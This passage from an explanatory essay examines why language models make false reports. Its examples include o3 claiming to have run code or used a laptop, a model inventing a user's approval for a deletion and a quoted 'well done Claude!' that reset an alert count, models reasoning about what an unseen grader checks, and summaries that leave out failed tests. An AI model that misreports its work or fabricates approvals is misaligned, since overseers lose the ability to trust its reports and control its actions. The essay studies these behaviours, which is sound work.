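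Human clinicians see unusual patients too, so the problem is more a difference in how much each can find out than a flaw specific to language models. Garcia and colleagues also acknowledge that the person in the snowstorm couldn't have seen a therapist. For someone in that position, the fair comparison is between a chatbot and no help at all.

Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the problem being unsolvable. Under what they call dynamic contextual certification, regulators and clinics would approve a chatbot for one group of patients in one setting at a time. Approval might start with closely supervised support for mild depression, extend to each new group only after tests with that group, and be withdrawn if harm emerged.

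*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight models in 16 simulated conversations in which a user's delusion grew over 12 turns. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. They did worse when the user only implied the delusion, as we would expect if models struggle mainly when the decisive detail is missing or faint.

There is much less evidence about other conditions. In *Findings from an independent multi-turn capture-risk evaluation*, a forum post covering 14 scenarios and eight models, every model reinforced a user's compulsive checking. Reassurance is a kind response to most worried people, but repeated reassurance can sustain a compulsion. This result comes from one scenario and one evaluator, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

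### A model that doubts the date

A model's training text ends before its release, but people use the model for months or years afterward. In November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, and it rejected the date, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model was offline, had training data only through 2024, and accused Karpathy of trickery. Once it had internet access, it accepted the date and apologized.

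Access to search did not always correct a model's mistaken assumptions about the present. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from early 2026, quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning before its answers. When the blogger asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described the search results as "alternate reality or satire". In other cases, its reasoning treated GPT-5.2 as a fictional model and the conversation as a likely test. The model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after reasoning at length about whether the present was imaginary.

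One explanation is that the model defaulted to the typical reading. In text written before 2025, almost everything about events in 2026 is a forecast or fiction. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to treat real news from 2026 as a forecast or fiction too.

An experiment in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, complicates that explanation. The paper examines supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The researchers gave models 800 requests to summarize documents dated 2026 and counted how often a model doubted that it was 2026. They then fine-tuned the same pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, changing only which models had written the example responses. The confusion persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not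 when they were the prompts' original responses, which came from two other companies' models.

The pretrained model was the same each time, so old pretraining text can't be a sufficient cause. The habit may still have begun there, with later models copying it from earlier ones. Google DeepMind also looked at the 734 prompts for which either set of responses mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to just those prompts removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Apparently the model needed examples of a better way to treat dates, and without them it picked up the doubt from the remaining Gemini responses.

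### Actions that never happened

People who write "I ran the code" have usually done so. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tools for doing so. In one conversation, it gave a user a number it said was prime and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user showed that the number was not prime, o3 said it had made a copying mistake. In another, it claimed to have done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *o3 Is a Lying Liar* collects similar reports from users, including one in which o3 claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds.

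The claims about code and about the laptop may have different origins. OpenAI describes o3 as a model that uses Python and web search while it reasons, so "I ran the code" could often be true when o3 has its tools. Transluce's conversations, in which it had no tools, were the atypical case. No version of o3 has owned a laptop or dialed a phone, so those claims could be true only of the people who wrote the training text.

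Transluce suggested another cause. The software that runs o3 removes the model's written reasoning from the conversation after each answer. If a user then asks how o3 arrived at the answer, the model no longer has that information and may produce a plausible account instead. Of o3's behaviors, this one most resembles confabulation in patients with memory loss.

Gemini 2.5 produced a similar claim about the date. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user quotes its output, which cites "my internal system clock and calendar data" as the basis for the claim. Another user objects that language models have no such clock. The model got the date wrong and invented the evidence for it.

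Developers now test for some of these errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes inventing output from a tool the model never had as a "self-awareness problem", separate from ignorance of facts. On 500 prompts that requested an unavailable tool, Opus 4.8 invented results less often than the other Claude models tested. Anthropic built the set from prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 had failed, so the results do not show how common the error is. In another test, the developer's instructions gave the model the role of a human professional, and users tried to find out whether they were talking to a person. Opus 4.8 acknowledged being an AI in 97% of cases.

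Models still sometimes invent things that people said to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a case in which the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and made up a quotation in which the user gave it. In another case, the model was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered when it claimed that someone had told it "well done Claude!" and reset the count. Such incidents were very rare, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models.

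### Inventing reasons for one's own behavior

Models also give false accounts of how they reach their answers. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced how it added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the size of the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

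Psychologists and philosophers also use "confabulation" in a wider sense that covers this. It includes sincere but invented reasons for one's own behavior, even when memory is intact. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the best-known examples in 1977. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

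More dramatic cases come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken claw, which only his left hemisphere could see, and a snowy scene, which only his right hemisphere could see. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had no information about the snow, so he explained the shovel by connecting it to the chicken claw.

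Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of such reports closely fits the addition example. They argued that people often don't observe the causes of their behavior, so they rely on shared ideas about what usually causes it. People who prefer one pair of stockings to another usually do so because of the fabric. People who add 36 and 59 on paper usually carry the 1, and people who explain addition usually describe that method. Claude gave this usual explanation, but it had calculated the sum differently.

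The philosopher William Hirstein's definition fits these examples less well. In *Brain Fiction* (2005), a person confabulates if they confidently make a claim that they believe on poor grounds, and they don't know the grounds are poor but should. The claim can be true. It's uncertain whether a language model believes its explanations, and the examples differ in how well they meet the "should know" condition. Claude's training probably didn't teach it how its own network adds numbers, so it's hard to say that it should have known. But o3 had learned plenty about what language models are, and nothing in the conversation suggested that it had a laptop, so its claim about the MacBook meets the condition better than Claude's account of addition does.

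### Evidence that models can sometimes report on themselves

If every self-report were an invention of this kind, a model could describe its internal activity correctly only by luck or by inference from ordinary text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by changing that activity directly. The researchers find the pattern that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and add it to the model's activity while the model processes a question about whether it detects an injected thought. Some trials have no injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test, and its prompt tells the model that half the trials are controls. In that test, researchers can also judge separately whether the model detects an injection and whether it names the right concept.

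Models sometimes passed. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and correctly connected it with capital letters, before the concept had visibly affected its writing. The timing matters because a model that had already started writing about shouting could have inferred the concept from its own text. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time even with the best settings.

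A single report can mix accurate and invented parts. Opus 4.1 also described the injected thought as "overly intense", and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cautions that such details may be embellishments suggested by the prompt. The split-brain patient's answer was also mixed, since he correctly connected the chicken picture to the claw he had seen.

These results rule out the claim that models never have access to their internal states. They don't make a model's ordinary explanations of its own reasoning trustworthy, because a model may detect a strong, artificial change in its activity and still be unable to detect the steps it used in a calculation.

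### False reports that pay

Some false reports may come from training incentives rather than missing self-knowledge. If a model earns a reward whenever its work looks finished, and the grader can't check everything, training may favor claims of success over admissions of failure. Transluce considered this a possible cause of o3's behavior. During the training of Opus 4.8, Anthropic found early versions of the model reasoning about what an unseen grader would check, which suggested that they prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. The final model did not clearly do this.

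A model that has learned to make false reports because they are rewarded should be able to give true ones when those are rewarded more, whereas a confabulating model should be unable to, because it lacks the relevant information.

One of Anthropic's tests is relevant here because the prompt contains all the facts, so the model has no gaps to fill. The model receives the record of a coding task that went partly wrong, for example with failed tests, and has to summarize the work as if it were its own. Claude Mythos Preview left out important problems in 27.6% of cases, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8. A lack of introspection can't explain these omissions, because the model only needed to read the record. Reward isn't necessarily the cause either. Programmers who summarize their work usually list what they achieved, so the model may have left out the failures because typical summaries do.

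Training that changes the reward provides a more direct test. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for getting a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. After its answer, the model writes a separate confession, which earns a reward only for honesty. The newsletter article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives the results for a version of GPT-5 on five hallucination tests:

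| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model therefore confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but also confessed falsely after about 21% of the answers that contained none. This is far better than confessing at random and indicates that the model could often identify its false statements, at least afterward. It doesn't show that the model had identified them as false while writing them, because it could have evaluated the finished answer as a reader would. The method also can't reveal errors that the model doesn't recognize.

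Anthropic examined the activity inside Mythos 5.1 and found some cases of what it calls "knowing fabrication", in which the activity indicated that the model was making something up. These cases are not confabulations in the medical or psychological sense.

Training can also produce such habits without rewarding them. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* concludes that most of the safety-relevant traits studied in Gemini come from pretraining and imitation of example responses rather than from reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't extend this conclusion to other companies' models. But if an example response includes a false claim that a check was run, a model can learn to make the same claim without ever being rewarded for deceiving a grader.
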